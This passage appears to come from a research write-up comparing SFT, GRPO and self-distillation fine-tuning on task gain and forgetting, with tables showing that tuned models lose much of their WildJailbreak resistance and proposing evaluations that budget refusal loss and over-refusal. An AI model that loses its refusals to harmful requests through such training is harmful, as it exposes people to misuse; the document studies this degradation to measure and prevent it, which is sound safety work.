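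| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

SFT had done worst in the first row, and retuning was enough for it to match GRPO there. In the other three rows, retuning removed 81% to 94% of the forgetting, but GRPO still forgot less on the 1B model and learned more in two of the three rows. The comparison also slightly favours SFT, because the team retuned SFT but kept GRPO's settings fixed.

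To compare the method more fully with demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, Joshi and colleagues ran both over the same learning rates and batch sizes. They picked the settings with the highest sum of task gain and retention on nine kinds of test.

| Task, Qwen2.5-7B | SFT: gain / drop | Self-distillation: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
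| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

The methods are roughly equal on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam, where SFT needed an already damaging learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ to learn well. With an average drop of at most 3 points, self-distillation can gain 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3.

Joshi and colleagues accept that self-distillation tolerates a wider range of learning rates than SFT, and they found that it usually caused smaller losses in old abilities even when the rate was too high. When they chose settings by the Science score alone, the drop in old abilities grew by 7.1 points for SFT and 3.2 for self-distillation. Many engineers choose settings this way, so robustness to bad settings is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that SFT necessarily causes forgetting.

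### Safety scores after careful tuning

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* includes WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest among its nine retention tests and reports their scores separately in the appendix. It is one of the few comparisons of SFT and self-distillation on ordinary tasks that give safety figures for both. The table shows scores for the tuned models, where higher is better.

| Model and task | WildJailbreak: start | SFT | Self-distillation | WildGuardTest: start | SFT | Self-distillation |
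|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Science | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| 7B, tool use | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B, bar exam | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| 14B, Science | 32.8 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| 14B, tool use | 32.8 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 14B, bar exam | 32.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Every score fell. On WildJailbreak, self-distillation lowered the score more than SFT in both Science runs and both tool-use runs, but slightly less on the bar exam. On WildGuardTest, each method did better in three of the six comparisons. After careful tuning, training on the student's own samples did not consistently protect against safety loss on these tests.

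On Science, self-distillation ended 2 to 3 points higher on the task, and learning more may explain some of the safety difference. That explanation doesn't fit tool use, where the 7B models reached the same task score with both methods, and the 14B model learned slightly more with SFT than with self-distillation and still did better on both safety tests. But the differences on tool use are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds for individual tests.

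Some of these losses are larger than the averages suggest. After Science training with self-distillation, the 14B model's nine-test average fell by 3.1 points, but its WildJailbreak score fell by 13.8 points, or 42% of its starting value. The paper counts this as mild forgetting, which is reasonable for the average but not for resistance to jailbreaks.

A lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. The team used the WildGuard classifier to judge each response and compared its verdict with the dataset's label. If a prompt is labeled harmless, a needless refusal may also lower the score. Incoherent text could also count as a failure to refuse. Joshi and colleagues found that most forgetting affected tests that require free writing. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. At such settings, a lower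 safety score could easily reflect a failure to write coherent text.

At the tuned settings, results on the other writing tests are evidence against incoherent output as the cause of the safety loss for Science and tool use. The 14B model that lost 42% of its WildJailbreak score wrote better code than before (71.2% against 63.9%) and did almost as well on MATH (74.5% against 76.2%). It could still produce coherent text, so its WildJailbreak score more likely fell because its responses to harmful requests changed. Its instruction-following, another product of post-training, also fell, from 70.4% to 56.8%.

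The bar-exam results are harder to interpret. SFT lowered the 7B model's scores by 19 points on MATH, 15 on coding and 23 on instruction-following, so some of its safety loss may come from a decline in its writing. Determining how much would require examining its responses.

### What a fair safety comparison needs

A comparison of training methods should hold task gain equal, because a method can appear safe if it 
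taught the model very little. The simplest way is to train models with each method at several settings and plot refusals against task score, so that readers can compare methods at the same score. The task must leave room for improvement, unlike MBPP in the masking experiments, and the test set needs far more than 97 questions.

Each method also needs equal tuning. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains the competing method, demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, at five or six learning rates from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$, but none of its five retention benchmarks measures refusal. Tuning can take fewer runs than a full search. On the 7B model, Joshi and colleagues found good SFT settings by trying four combinations instead of 21, starting with small batches and searching for the highest learning rate that kept forgetting below 2 points. Measured by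 the sum of gain and retention, that search matched the best settings on Science and tool use and came within 2.7 points of them on the bar exam.

Selecting by average retention can still choose a model that has lost much of its safety. Joshi and colleagues also use a rule that maximises task gain within a forgetting budget, and researchers could give refusal a budget of its own:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \text{task gain}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{fall in refusals}(\lambda)\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{rise in over-refusal}(\lambda)\le\delta$$

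where $\lambda$ now stands for the whole set of training settings. For each harmful request, the evaluation should record whether the model refused, gave usable help or wrote something that was neither. The third category would separate broken generation from compliance.

The starting model must refuse often enough for a drop in refusals to be measurable, and plain SFT must cause such a drop. Gemma's AdvBench results don't meet the second condition, and Qwen2.5-7B's low starting score on WildJailbreak barely meets the first.

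None of this yet separates the effect of authorship from that of perplexity. To separate them, researchers could build three training sets from the same prompts: the model's own correct answers, another model's correct answers with the same perplexity under the starting model, and reference answers with the surprising tokens masked. They would train on each set at several learning rates, with the same number of tokens counting toward the loss. If all three sets preserved refusals equally well for the same task gain, authorship would add nothing, and engineers wouldn't need to sample answers from the model being trained. If the model's own answers still did better, researchers could resample them during training to test whether using answers from the current model helps more.
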